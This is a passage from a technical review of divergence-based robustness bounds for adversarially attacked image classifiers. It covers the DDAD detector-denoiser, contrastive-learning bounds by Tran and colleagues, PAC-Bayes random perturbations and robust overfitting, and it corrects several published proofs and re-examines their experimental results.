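The three terms in squared MMD cancel if the distributions are the same. Each term is an average over pairs of images, so a sample gives an unbiased estimate. MMD also restricts the functions compared. It is the largest difference in average between clean and attacked data over all functions whose norm, as defined by the kernel k, is at most 1. If k never exceeds 1, these functions lie between −1 and 1, so MMD is at most twice the total variation. MMD therefore gives another lower bound on total variation, and the theorem doesn't hold with MMD in place of total variation.

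DDAD works in three stages.

1. It fits the kernel, which combines the pixels with the features of the trained classifier. The fit maximises the estimate of MMD² divided by its standard deviation, so that the statistic separates clean from attacked batches as reliably as possible.
2. It trains a denoiser, a network that turns an attacked image back into something like a clean one. The training adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.25 to attacked images, and minimises the MMD² between the denoised and clean images plus 0.01 times the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the denoised images.
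3. In use, it compares each batch of 100 images with a set of clean ones. If the statistic is below a threshold, the batch goes straight to the classifier. Otherwise it goes through the denoiser first.

The results were better than those of the defences Zhang and colleagues chose for comparison, which date from 2019 to 2023. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each row of the table, other than DDAD's, shows the defence of that type with the highest accuracy under attack.

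| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.51% | 63.38% | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Purification (denoising every input) | 90.16% | 55.82% | 70.74% | 42.15% |
| DDAD | 94.16% | 67.53% | 78.61% | 53.85% |

With a larger network on CIFAR-10, DDAD's lead over adversarial training shrank to about 1 percentage point, 67.68% against 66.56%. Adversarial training was tested against AutoAttack, while DDAD and purification were tested against projected gradient descent with gradients averaged over the random noise. That attack lowered DDAD's accuracy more than AutoAttack did.

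### Does evading the detector limit the attack?

Zhang and colleagues use their theorem to explain why such detectors should hold up against an attacker who knows about them. To evade detection, the attacker must bring the attacked data closer to clean data. By the theorem, this lowers the upper bound on the loss, so evading detection would limit the attack's success.

The argument is sound for exact total variation. If a detector reliably caught every batch with a total variation above 0.1, an undetected attack could raise the error by at most 10 percentage points. But DDAD's detector applies a threshold to a kernel statistic computed on 100 images, and an attacker can lower that statistic while total variation stays high.

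In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results, for example, accuracy under attack falls from 53.75% to 0.46% when the detector's threshold is raised from 0.025 to 0.030. Nearly all attacked batches must therefore have a statistic between these values, and the classifier gets almost every image wrong once they pass the detector. The error rate rises from 21.39% on clean images to 99.54%, so the total variation between clean and attacked data is at least 0.78. If the kernel never exceeds 1, a value of 0.03 for MMD² shows only that total variation is at least 0.09, so passing the detector would not have limited this attack at all.

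The experiments also don't test an attacker who tries to evade the detector. Zhang and colleagues' attack, as printed, moves the images at each step in the direction that raises the sum of the statistic and 0.01 times the classification loss. An attacker trying to evade detection would lower the statistic. The printed attack therefore makes detection easier, and the 67.53% accuracy probably overstates accuracy under a well-designed attack.

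Results on batches that mix clean and attacked images support the same conclusion. When 10% of a CIFAR-10 batch is attacked, DDAD labels 91.22% of the batch correctly. If the detector had flagged all such batches, accuracy could not have exceeded 86.6%, because the denoiser cuts accuracy on clean images to 85.07%. Most of the batches must therefore have gone to the undefended classifier, which got roughly two thirds of the attacked images right. Undefended networks usually get none right when an attack targets them directly, so this attack was evidently aimed at the denoiser. An attacker who expected the batch to pass the detector could have done better by targeting the classifier alone.

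DDAD's robustness doesn't come from its detector. With the denoiser alone, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 71.76%, about 4 points higher than with the detector. The detector raises accuracy on clean images from 85.07% to 94.16% because clean batches skip the denoiser, a benefit that doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The figures for these methods come from different years and are mostly of historical interest. All figures below are for a budget of 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031.

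| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, as measured for DIAL | 85.10% | 51.52% | AutoAttack |
| DIAL, also perturbing the network's weights in training | 85.91% | 56.78% | AutoAttack |
| DDAD (2025) | 94.16% | 67.53% | gradient descent averaged over noise |
| Most robust model on RobustBench (2026) | 93.6% | 73.10% | gradient approximation |

The model in the last row labels each image separately, whereas DDAD needs a batch of about 100 before its detector is stable.

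## A chi-squared bound for robust contrastive learning

The chi-squared bound by Tran and colleagues is the first step in a longer argument about networks that learn features without labels. That argument ends in a generalisation bound and a training method, so readers can follow what happens to a divergence from theorem to experiment.

Contrastive learning trains a classifier in two phases. The first phase takes unlabelled images and makes two altered copies of each, for instance by cropping or recolouring it. A network g turns the copies into features z and z⁺, called a positive pair, and training makes them similar to each other and different from the features z₁, …, z_m of other images, called negatives. The usual loss for this is InfoNCE:

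InfoNCE = −E ln [ e^{z·z⁺/τ} / (e^{z·z⁺/τ} + Σ e^{z·z_j/τ}) ]

All features have length 1, so z·z⁺ lies between −1 and 1. The temperature τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced the method SimCLR, tested temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10. The second phase uses labelled images to train a linear classifier W on the finished features.

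Tran and colleagues study how the first phase of training can limit the damage when an attacker perturbs the finished classifier's inputs. They describe their work as the first theory of this question, but Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, had already used Rademacher complexity to bound the classifier's loss under attack by a contrastive loss under attack. Tran and colleagues' bound is new in using the divergence between adversarial and clean data.

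### Theorem 4.1 and the square root

Let ℓ be the cross-entropy loss of the linear classifier and L its average on clean data. Theorem 4.1 states that

E_{P_adv}[√ℓ] ≤ √L × (1 + √χ²(P_adv‖P))

This is the uncentred chi-squared bound derived earlier, with √ℓ in place of ℓ. The proof uses Cauchy–Schwarz, which squares the loss, so taking the square root first leaves the ordinary cross-entropy loss in the bound instead of the average of ℓ², which nothing in the first phase of training controls. The next theorem relates the cross-entropy loss to InfoNCE.

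The proof bounds the averages of √ℓ and √ℓ × (r − 1) separately, where r is the density ratio. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz directly to E_P[√ℓ × r] gives the bound √L × √(1 + χ²), which is never larger than the sum of the two separate bounds.

A bound on the average of √ℓ barely constrains the average of ℓ, but it does limit the error rate. When a classifier picks the wrong label, it gives the right one a probability of at most ½, so ℓ is at least ln 2 and √ℓ at least 0.83. The error rate under attack is therefore at most E_{P_adv}[√ℓ]/0.83. If the clean cross-entropy is 0.05, Theorem 4.1 guarantees an error rate below 50% only when the chi-squared divergence is below 0.74, while the direct version guarantees it for divergences up to 2.5.

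### Inputs or labelled pairs?

As printed, the theorem compares distributions of inputs. The proof in the appendix starts with labelled pairs and gets from them to inputs through a definition. It writes the distribution of attacked pairs as

P_adv(x, y) = P(y | x) × P_adv(x)

and describes this as the distribution of (a(x), y). The two are the same only under the shared-labelling assumption, or its version for noisy labels, which the theorem does not list among its conditions. Without the assumption, the bound holds for the divergence between pairs.

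The second part of the theorem compares features and makes the same move with P(y | z), which is harder to defend. Take the earlier example in which class A has the clean feature −1, class B has +1, and an attack can give any input either feature. For any linear classifier without a constant term, the attacker can choose the feature that it gets wrong, so the average of √ℓ under attack is at least 0.83. Large weights bring the clean loss close to 0, and the attack then swaps the two features. The swap leaves the feature distribution unchanged, so the chi-squared divergence is 0 and the printed bound can be made arbitrarily close to 0, well below 0.83. The second part is therefore false in general, and the rest of the argument builds on it. Comparing the features of each class separately would repair it.

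### From the classifier's loss to InfoNCE

Theorem 4.2 replaces the clean loss L, which requires labels, with InfoNCE, which doesn't. The proof picks a particular linear classifier whose weight vector W_c for each class c is the average clean feature of that class. Its loss on an example of class c with features z is

−W_c·z/τ + ln Σ_y e^{W_y·z/τ}

1. Averaged over the data, the first term equals the average of −z·z⁺/τ over positive pairs, provided that a positive pair consists of two independent draws from one class.
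2. By convexity, e^{W_y·z/τ} is at most the average of e^{z·z⁻/τ} over images z⁻ of class y. The sum over classes therefore becomes an average over negatives.
3. Replacing that average with m sampled negatives adds an error that shrinks as m grows.

For C equally common classes, the result is

L ≤ InfoNCE − ln m + ln C + (error from sampling negatives)

Tran and colleagues leave out the term ln C, where C is the number of classes. In step 2 of the proof, they turn an average over classes into a sum by dropping the factor 1/C. The omission makes the theorem false. Suppose there are ten classes, 512 negatives and a temperature of 0.5, and the network maps each class to a single point, with the ten points as far apart as possible. InfoNCE is then 4.62 and ln 512 is 6.24, so the paper's upper bound on the cross-entropy is −1.61, which has no real square root. Adding ln 10 raises the bound to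 0.69, just above the true loss of 0.68.

Other papers also include the term. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, add the logarithm of the ratio of classes to negatives when they compare the two losses, and *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (2025) includes it in both its upper and lower bounds. The term is constant, so its gradient is zero and it doesn't affect training, but it does affect how much the bound guarantees. The features in the example are the best possible for this kind of classifier, so with ten classes and a temperature of 0.5, the clean loss can't fall below 0.68. Dividing its square root, 0.825, by 0.83 bounds the error rate at 99%, so the corrected theorem guarantees almost nothing even if the attack changes nothing. At a temperature of 0.1, the same calculation gives 1.4%.

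The condition in step 1 is also a problem. Finding two images of the same class requires labels, and *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) identifies such pairs as the distinguishing feature of supervised contrastive learning. The experiments instead use two altered copies of one image. Zhang, Wang and Wang point out that these copies are far from independent. They also construct positive pairs for which a network matches every pair perfectly and spreads its features evenly, yet the classifier built on those features does no better than guessing. Bounds for realistic pairs therefore need extra terms. In *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?*, these terms measure how widely the features of a class vary and how far off the features are when an alteration has changed an image's class.

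Theorem 4.2 also replaces the chi-squared divergence for one attack with its maximum over all attacks within the budget. This removes the dependence on W, which doesn't exist yet in the first phase, but the maximum is usually infinite, as shown earlier.

### The finite-sample term and flat minima

InfoNCE in the theorem is an expected loss. Theorem 4.3 bounds it by a loss on N training examples, each consisting of a positive pair and its negatives. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with θ for the network's T weights,

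InfoNCE(θ) ≤ max over θ′ within ρ of θ of [sample InfoNCE(θ′)] + (1/√N) × [(T/2) ln(1 + ‖θ‖²/(Tσ²)) + ln(1/δ) + smaller terms]

Here σ is ρ/(√T + √ln N), so Tσ² is close to ρ² for a large network. The proof uses PAC-Bayesian theory to bound the average loss of networks whose weights have normal noise of size σ added. Nearly all of these networks lie within ρ of θ, so their average sample loss is at most the worst sample loss within that distance, plus a small correction. The proof then replaces the average loss it has bounded with the loss of θ itself, without comment. This step is valid only if the noise doesn't lower the loss on average.

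The maximum favours flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for them. At each step it moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

The theorem's bound is vacuous for the networks in the experiments. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If ‖θ‖ equals ρ, the first term in the brackets contributes about 17,000, while InfoNCE with 512 negatives and a temperature of 0.5 cannot exceed 10.2. The bound is below 10.2 only if ‖θ‖ is less than about 2% of ρ. Using N = 50,000 also overstates the sample size, because the theorem requires independent examples. Each example uses more than 500 images, so CIFAR-10 provides only about 97 examples that have no images in common.

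### Theorem 4.7 replaces chi-squared with total variation

The second route to a bound avoids chi-squared. It uses the f-divergence with generator |t − 1|, which is twice the total variation and so never exceeds 2. Omitting the constants that come from the number of negatives and classes, Theorem 4.7 states that

E_{P_adv}[√ℓ] ≤ √( max over attacks of [InfoNCE_adv + (1/τ + e^{1/τ}) × 2TV] )

In InfoNCE_adv, the first image of each positive pair (the anchor) is clean and the second is attacked. TV is the total variation between clean and attacked features. The appendix computes TV within each class and then averages, so the comparison uses labels, although Theorem 4.1 uses the same symbol for a comparison without them.

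The factor in front of the divergence is 9.4 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1. The next table gives the resulting penalty, before taking the root, for a total variation of 0.1. It also gives the highest cross-entropy that a classifier made of class averages can have with ten classes.

| Temperature | 1/τ + e^{1/τ} | Penalty at TV = 0.1 | Highest possible loss | Penalty with a better proof |
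|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,036 | 4,407 | 22.2 | 2.0 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the penalty alone exceeds the highest possible loss once total variation passes 0.0005. At a temperature of 0.5, the threshold is 0.33. Theorem 4.7 is therefore uninformative at the lower temperature unless total variation is tiny, even though that temperature made Theorem 4.2 useful.

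The exponential is avoidable. It appears because the proof bounds s(z), the logarithm of the average of e^{z·z⁻/τ} over negatives, by e^{1/τ}. The average lies between e^{−1/τ} and e^{1/τ}, so s(z) lies between −1/τ and 1/τ.

Another slip in the proof concerns the weights. They start as class averages of attacked features and then stand in for averages of clean ones. Using clean averages throughout fixes this and gives a better result:

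1. The similarity term in the attacked loss becomes the average of −z·z⁺/τ with z clean and z⁺ attacked, exactly as in InfoNCE_adv.
2. The other term is at most ln C plus the average of s(z) over attacked features. InfoNCE_adv has the average over clean features instead. Since s(z) has a range of 2/τ, the two averages differ by at most (2/τ) × TV.

The penalty is now (2/τ) × TV, as in the last column of the table. The total variation compares features without labels. Labels enter only through InfoNCE_adv, so the argument needs no shared-labelling assumption. The argument also bounds the average of ℓ itself, so it no longer needs the square root.

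The divergence enters the bound in step 2 because the attacked loss depends on the average of s(z) over attacked features, while InfoNCE_adv, whose anchor is clean, uses the average over clean features. If InfoNCE_adv attacked the anchor instead of the second image of the pair, the two averages would be the same and the divergence would drop out of the bound. So the theorem gives no reason to think that robust features require a small divergence.

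Tran and colleagues finally take a weighted average of the two bounds. The average is also a valid bound, but it is never tighter than the smaller of the two. It is infinite whenever the maximum chi-squared divergence is infinite, unless the bound containing that divergence gets zero weight.

### The attacker, the discriminator and the network

The training method turns each term into an objective. For every batch of images it does the following:

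1. It makes two altered copies of each image.
2. It perturbs the second copy within the budget, so as to raise InfoNCE_adv plus a multiple of the discriminator's score. The score is high when the discriminator tells clean features from attacked ones.
3. It updates the discriminator to raise the score.
4. It updates the network to lower three things at once: InfoNCE_adv, the InfoNCE loss on clean copies (using SAM) and the discriminator's score.

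(The main text of the paper prints the clean loss in step 4 with a minus sign, which would make training raise it. The appendix has a plus.)

The maximum over attacks in the theorem includes the divergence, so the attacker there tries to make its examples easy to detect, unlike the attacker in DDAD's argument, who wants to escape notice.

The discriminator is a single linear layer on 128 features. With equal numbers of clean and attacked examples, it can achieve a lower training loss than random guessing only if the average clean and attacked feature vectors differ, so step 4 in effect pulls these two averages together. Suppose the clean features are split equally between two opposite points on a circle, and the attacked features between the two points midway between them on the circle. Both averages are zero, so the discriminator can't distinguish clean from attacked features, although the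 total variation distance between them is 1.

The discriminator also uses the wrong layer. Its input is the output of a projection head, a small network on top of the features that is discarded before the second phase. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence after the projection head is at most the divergence between the features that the classifier will use, so a small value after the head doesn't imply a small value before it.

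### Jensen–Shannon in place of the other divergences

Neither theorem contains the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS), but it is what a discriminator measures. If D(z) is the discriminator's probability that z is clean,

JS = 2 ln 2 + max over D of [E_P ln D(z) + E_{P_adv} ln(1 − D(z))]

with JS running from 0 to 2 ln 2 as before. The best D gives each point its true probability of being clean. Any other D gives a lower estimate.

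The replacement makes sense for Theorem 4.7 because each divergence is small when the other is. An inequality due to Topsøe, which *Lower bounds for the minimax risk using f-divergences and applications* (2010) proves more simply, implies that TV ≤ √JS. In the other direction, JS is at most 2 ln 2 × TV, a classical bound that *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) also recovers. Because of the square root in the first bound, a JS of 0.01 still allows a TV of up to 0.1.

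It doesn't work for Theorems 4.1 and 4.2, because a small JS doesn't guarantee a small chi-squared. In the earlier example of an attack that sends 1% of the data into a very rare region, chi-squared grows without limit as the region gets rarer, while JS stays below 0.014. The bound holds in the other direction. *Some properties and applications of the new quantum f-divergences* (2025) proves, for quantum states and so for ordinary distributions too, that JS is at most a quarter of the sum of the two chi-squared divergences (an eighth under that paper's definition, which halves JS). *Strongly Convex Divergences* gives a partial converse, in which JS bounds a chi-squared divergence between mixtures of the two distributions, because mixing caps the density ratio.

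A trained discriminator could therefore support the total-variation approach if it were strong enough and used the right features, but it can't support the argument's initial bound.

### What the experiments show

Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The attack budget was 8/255 throughout. Training used seven steps of projected gradient descent, and testing used twenty steps as well as AutoAttack. They trained the final linear classifier either on clean images or on attacked ones. RoCL and CLAE are two early methods that attack the contrastive loss during training. AdvCL is a later, stronger method, and the last row shows it combined with the new method.

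| Method on CIFAR-10 | Clean-trained classifier: clean | AutoAttack | Attack-trained classifier: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 76.35% | 34.23% | 71.11% | 37.07% |
| CLAE | 76.53% | 34.62% | 72.54% | 37.70% |
| Tran and colleagues | 85.08% | 38.60% | 81.41% | 41.02% |
| AdvCL | 86.53% | 39.76% | 83.26% | 42.06% |
| AdvCL with the new method | 90.03% | 40.82% | 87.81% | 42.85% |

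The improvement is larger on clean images than on attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, with a classifier trained on clean images, the method beat RoCL by 17 points on clean images and by 0.7 under AutoAttack. Adding it to four other recent methods raised their AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 to 1.4 points. When the features came from CIFAR-10 and the classifier was trained on STL-10, another set of photographs, accuracy rose from RoCL's 23.44% to 24.61% under AutoAttack and from RoCL's 57.74% to 69.83% on clean images.

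The ablation removes SAM and the discriminator while keeping both contrastive losses. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under the 20-step attack:

| Version | Clean-trained classifier: clean | Attacked | Attack-trained classifier: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 84.44% | 40.91% | 80.95% | 45.16% |
| SAM only | 84.74% | 41.04% | 81.35% | 45.37% |
| Discriminator only | 84.41% | 41.51% | 81.04% | 45.52% |
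| Both | 85.08% | 41.69% | 81.41% | 46.19% |

With a clean-trained classifier, RoCL's accuracy under this attack is 38.52%. The version without SAM or the discriminator is 2.4 points better, and adding both gains another 0.8 points. Most of the gain over RoCL therefore comes from something else, most likely the InfoNCE loss on clean images. In a further set of runs, raising the weight of that loss from 0 to 2 increased clean accuracy from 70.54% to 84.80% and accuracy under attack from 38.97% to 41.78%. This is consistent with the factor √L in Theorem 4.1, which means that a lower clean loss also lowers the bound on the loss under attack. The result is notable because in ordinary adversarial training, more weight on clean images often reduces robustness.

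Adding the discriminator alone raises accuracy under attack from 40.91% to 41.51%, or 60 more correct images out of 10,000. Sampling error on each figure is about half a point, so this comparison by itself is weak evidence. Further runs on both datasets, with different weights for the clean loss, give 28 comparisons with and without the discriminator. It helped in 23 of them, and the average gain over all 28 was 0.23 points. On CIFAR-100 it helped in 13 of 14, so the effect is probably real but very small.

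A small gain is weak support for the theory because it could have other causes. The discriminator changes the adversarial examples that the network trains on, and its term in the network's loss further trains the network to treat clean and attacked images alike. The ablation measures accuracy, not divergence. Training a new, stronger discriminator on the features from each trained version of the network would show whether the divergence fell.

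The accuracies suggest that adding SAM and the discriminator hardly reduced the divergence between clean and attacked data. The total variation between clean and attacked labelled features is at least the drop in accuracy, which is 43.5 points without them and 43.4 points with both. At a temperature of 0.5, a total variation of 0.434 makes the penalty in Theorem 4.7 about 8.1, which is more than the highest loss the classifier could have.

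## Which adversary the bound covers

A divergence compares clean data with the output of one attack on one classifier, so a bound that uses it limits the loss under that attack only. Using such a bound requires choosing the attack first, and there are four main choices.

| Adversary | What the bound limits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The attack used in measurement, such as 20 steps of projected gradient descent | loss under that attack | another attack may do more harm |
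| The strongest attack within the budget | worst-case adversarial loss | nobody can compute it for a large network |
| The maximum divergence over all attacks within the budget | worst-case adversarial loss | it can be infinite when every attack is harmless |
| A random perturbation fixed in advance | average loss under random perturbation | an attacker who searches can do far more harm |

The CIFAR-10 model tested with two attacks shows the limit of the first choice. AutoAttack causes an error of 24.7%, so a valid bound for AutoAttack could be that low, but the other attack raises the error to 26.9%, exceeding that bound.

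A bound computed for the strongest attack also covers every other attack. Under the zero-one loss, many attacks tie for strongest, because changes to inputs that they cannot turn into errors do not affect the loss. The bound holds for each of these attacks, so one can use the one with the smallest divergence. For total variation, that attack moves only the inputs it turns into errors, which gives the circular bound described earlier.

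### Random perturbations instead of the strongest attack

Viallard, Vidot and colleagues (2021), in *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker draw a perturbation at random from a distribution that may depend on the example. They study weighted majority votes on problems with two classes. Let L_rand be the probability that the vote mislabels an example after one random perturbation, and L_m the probability that at least one of m independent draws fools it. Their Proposition 3 puts these in order:

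L_rand ≤ L_m ≤ L_max

Drawing more perturbations raises L_m towards L_max, but sometimes very slowly. If, for each example, one in a million allowed perturbations makes the vote wrong, 100 draws have a 0.01% chance of including one, while the strongest attack always succeeds.

Proposition 4 limits the gap:

L_max ≤ L_rand + TV(P_max, P_rand)

P_max is the distribution of labelled examples after the strongest attack, and P_rand is their distribution after a random perturbation. The bound is the additive bound with randomly perturbed data in place of clean data. In the one-in-a-million case, the total variation between P_max and P_rand is at least 0.999999.

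Random perturbations have the advantage of fitting PAC-Bayesian theory, because one can fix their distribution in advance. Let π be the prior over voters and ρ the weights after training. With probability at least 1 − δ over n examples and their perturbations, every ρ satisfies

kl(sample loss‖expected loss) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln((n + 1)/δ)]/n

Both losses are averages over individual voters, and doubling the bound on the expected loss gives a bound on L_rand for the vote. The number of perturbations per example does not appear in the bound. A hundred perturbed copies of one image depend on each other, so they count as one observation.

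The perturbations can't target the finished vote, so Viallard and colleagues attack the vote weighted by the prior, which they train on separate data. They then add 100 different samples of slight uniform noise. They use projected gradient descent and IFGSM, a similar attack that starts at the clean input. The next table shows results for telling handwritten 4s from 9s, with a Euclidean budget of 1 and voters that output only −1 or +1. The last column estimates L_max using the finished vote's error under the ordinary attack.

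| Training | Attack | Measured L_rand | Bound on L_rand | Error under ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | IFGSM | 15.7% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| Images with uniform noise | IFGSM | 12.8% | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| IFGSM examples | IFGSM | 7.6% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Gradient-descent examples | Gradient descent | 11.1% | 36.0% | 14.8% |

In the first two rows, the ordinary attack causes more errors than the bound allows. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns L_rand. But Viallard and colleagues conclude that their bounds also "give non-vacuous guarantees on the classical risks", meaning L_max. The results in their main text and the last two rows here fit that conclusion, but the first two rows, which come from their appendix, do not.

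Proposition 4 gives a guarantee for L_max by adding the total variation between the two perturbed distributions to the bound. In the second row, this total variation must be at least about 0.31, the difference between 44.2% and 12.8%, which raises the bound from 31.6% to at least 63%. Viallard and colleagues never measure the total variation, so their experiments provide no bound on L_max.

For a vote trained on noisy images with the matching objective, taking the worst of the 100 perturbations raises the measured error to 28.1%, still below the 44.2% that the ordinary attack again reaches. The bound on the worst-of-100 error is 63.3%. A version of the bound that is easier to optimise gives 90.7%, because it adds a different total variation, which measures how much the voters disagree about which perturbation is worst. With voters that can output any number between −1 and +1, that version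 gives 212%.

### A harmless attack with the largest possible divergence

Taking the maximum over all attacks avoids the weakness of random perturbations but also includes harmless attacks, such as the small lift off a thin surface. The same problem arises when clean data fill whole intervals. Suppose clean inputs are single numbers spread evenly over [−1.2, −1] and [1, 1.2], the label is the input's sign, and the perturbation budget is 0.5. A classifier that outputs the input's sign is always right on clean data. It is also right under every attack, because no attack can move an input closer to zero than 0.5.

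An attack that moves every point outward by 0.5 puts the positive inputs in [1.5, 1.7] and the negative ones in [−1.7, −1.5], where clean data never fall. Total variation is therefore 1, and KL and chi-squared are infinite. The additive bound gives a worst-case error of 0 + 1, or 100%, although the true value is 0.

Moving every point inward by 0.5 produces the same divergences as moving it outward by 0.5, but has the opposite effect on a smooth loss. For the logistic loss ln(1 + e^{−5∣x∣}), an input at 1.1 has a clean loss of 0.004. The outward shift reduces this to 0.0003, and the inward shift raises it to 0.049. An attack that maximises the divergence may therefore reduce the loss.

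The maximum also does not depend on the classifier. Suppose the threshold moves from 0 to 0.6. Clean accuracy is still perfect, but an attacker can now move any input between 1 and 1.1 to below the threshold, which gives a worst-case error of 25%. The maximum total variation is 1 for both classifiers. If we instead use the attack that moves the least probability among those that cause the most error, total variation is 0 for the first classifier and 0.25 for the second, and both bounds are exact.

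DART's worst-case divergence and the contrastive bounds of Tran and colleagues both take a maximum over attacks that include such harmless ones. The bounds remain valid, but a large value is not evidence that the classifier is vulnerable.

### Adversarial data become harder to learn during training

Even a well-chosen attack produces different data as the classifier changes. In *On Robust Overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) studied how these data change during adversarial training. They wanted to explain robust overfitting, the late rise in error on attacked test images.

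Their experiment has four steps:

1. Run adversarial training with projected gradient descent and save the network at regular checkpoints.
2. At each checkpoint, perturb all training and test images against the saved network.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed training images, with no further attack.
4. Measure its error on the perturbed test images.

Training and test images in steps 3 and 4 come from the same adversarial distribution, so the test error measures how hard that distribution is to learn. This error rose sharply when robust overfitting began.

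| Dataset | Earlier checkpoint | Test error | Later checkpoint | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 3.6% | 120 | 23.89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 19% | 120 | 48.99% |
| Ten-class version of ImageNet | 20 | 21.65% | 60 | 38.52% |

On MNIST, where robust overfitting did not occur, the test error stayed low throughout. On CIFAR-10, Tian and Mao also found that increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced both robust overfitting and the new networks' test error. This correlation does not establish that harder data cause the overfitting.

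The attack may also make the early data artificially easy to classify. It uses the correct label of every image, including test images, to choose the perturbation. If it pushes all images of a class in similar directions, a new network can learn the perturbation as a sign of the class. This would fit the early error of 3.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the roughly 4% that Tian and Mao quote for ordinary training on clean images. The later rise in error could then mean that the perturbations had become less consistent.

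Tian and Mao measure consistency by what they call local dispersion. They start the attack from two random points within the budget around the same image, and take the average squared distance between the two results. Let γ be its average over images. For n examples with d colour values each, a loss between 0 and M and a Lipschitz constant k, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between sample loss and expected loss is at most

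(2k/√n) × (√γ + ε√d) + (2M/√n) × (1 + √(ln(1/δ)/2))

The theorem applies only to a classifier chosen without looking at the sample, and for such a classifier Hoeffding's inequality already gives a smaller bound that does not involve dispersion. With 10,000 examples, M = 1 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound on the gap is 0.014, while the last term of the theorem's bound alone is 0.044. The networks in the experiments were trained on the sample, so neither result covers them.

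On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, dispersion grew during training, as did the angles between the attack's results from different starting points. Meanwhile, the average distance between clean images and their attacked versions fell. That average is an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance between clean and adversarial data, so the limit tightened while the adversarial data became harder to learn. A small distance from clean data therefore doesn't mean that adversarial data is easy to learn.

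### Adding up the shifts between training rounds

Some recent bounds follow the adversarial distribution through training by adding up its changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, give a bound with three parts for a classifier trained over T rounds:

adversarial loss ≤ average sample loss over the rounds + (k/T) × Σ W(P_t, P_{t+1}) + error term

Here P_t is the distribution of the training data in round t, W is the Wasserstein distance and k is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. They credit the bound to earlier work by Shi and Liu on curriculum adversarial training, which makes the attacks harder in stages.

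The derivation assumes that the final classifier's expected loss is at most the average over all rounds. This can fail under robust overfitting, where the expected loss rises late in training. Suppose the data stop changing and the expected loss is 0.2 for nine rounds, then 0.5 in the tenth. The shifts add nothing to the bound, so even with unlimited data it equals the average loss of 0.23, less than half the final classifier's expected loss.

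Wang and colleagues use the bound to motivate training on clean images before adversarial training. They report comparable or better robustness with 8% to 25% less computation. The early rounds use no attacks, which saves computation whether or not the bound holds.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, derive a related bound without that assumption. Let h_t be the classifier after round t, and let P_t now be the adversarial distribution for the strongest attack on h_t. Their argument runs as follows:

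1. In round t, training lowers the loss on the current adversarial data, so h_t does at least as well on P_{t−1} as h_{t−1} did.
2. The attacker then adapts to h_t, which changes the distribution from P_{t−1} to P_t. For a Lipschitz loss, this raises the loss by at most k × W(P_t, P_{t−1}).
3. Chaining these steps from any round t to the end limits the final loss by the loss of h_t on P_{t−1} plus all the later shifts.
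4. A weighted average over the starting rounds gives the theorem.

With equal weights, this becomes

L_max(h_T) ≤ (1/T) × Σ (loss of h_t on P_{t−1}) + (k/T) × Σ t × W(P_t, P_{t−1})

The version above avoids an error in the printed theorem, which covers a wider class of losses but has the wrong exponent on the distance. When the loss is Lipschitz and the paper's parameter q is 1, the printed formula squares the distance. Suppose the classifier outputs its input x, the correct output is 0 and the loss is ∣x∣. Moving every input from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1, but the printed formula gives a bound of only 0.02.

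Summing over rounds also makes the bound looser than it needs to be. The theorem allows any weights, so we can put all the weight on the last round:

L_max(h_T) ≤ (loss of h_T on P_{T−1}) + k × W(P_T, P_{T−1})

By steps 1 and 2, this bound is never larger than the bound with any other weights. Only the last shift matters, so the theorem gives no reason to control the early ones. Step 1 is also doubtful in practice, because it requires every update to lower the expected loss, while training uses only a sample. Once a network starts to overfit, updates can lower the sample loss and raise the expected loss.

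Zhang and colleagues nonetheless aim their remedy, RobustLT, at the early shifts, which they expect to be the largest. It raises the perturbation budget gradually from zero. The paper is about datasets in which some classes have far more images than others, so RobustLT also gives rarer classes a larger budget. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has 50 times as many images as its rarest, RobustLT raised accuracy under AutoAttack for all six training methods tested, by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. Because RobustLT combines the gradual increase with class-specific budgets, these gains are weak evidence for the theory of shifts. Tian and Mao also found that the adversarial data became harder to learn later in training, when Zhang and colleagues expect the shifts to be small.

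### A KL divergence that should be large

In the bounds so far, a smaller divergence gives a better guarantee. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, prove a bound in which a larger KL divergence is better, because it compares different distributions. For each clean image they define two distributions over possible images:

- q describes random perturbations. In their experiments with the method it is normal noise around the clean image.
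- v is proportional to e^{cℓ}, where ℓ is the classifier's cross-entropy loss and c is a positive constant. It gives high probability to images with a high loss, however far they are from the clean one.

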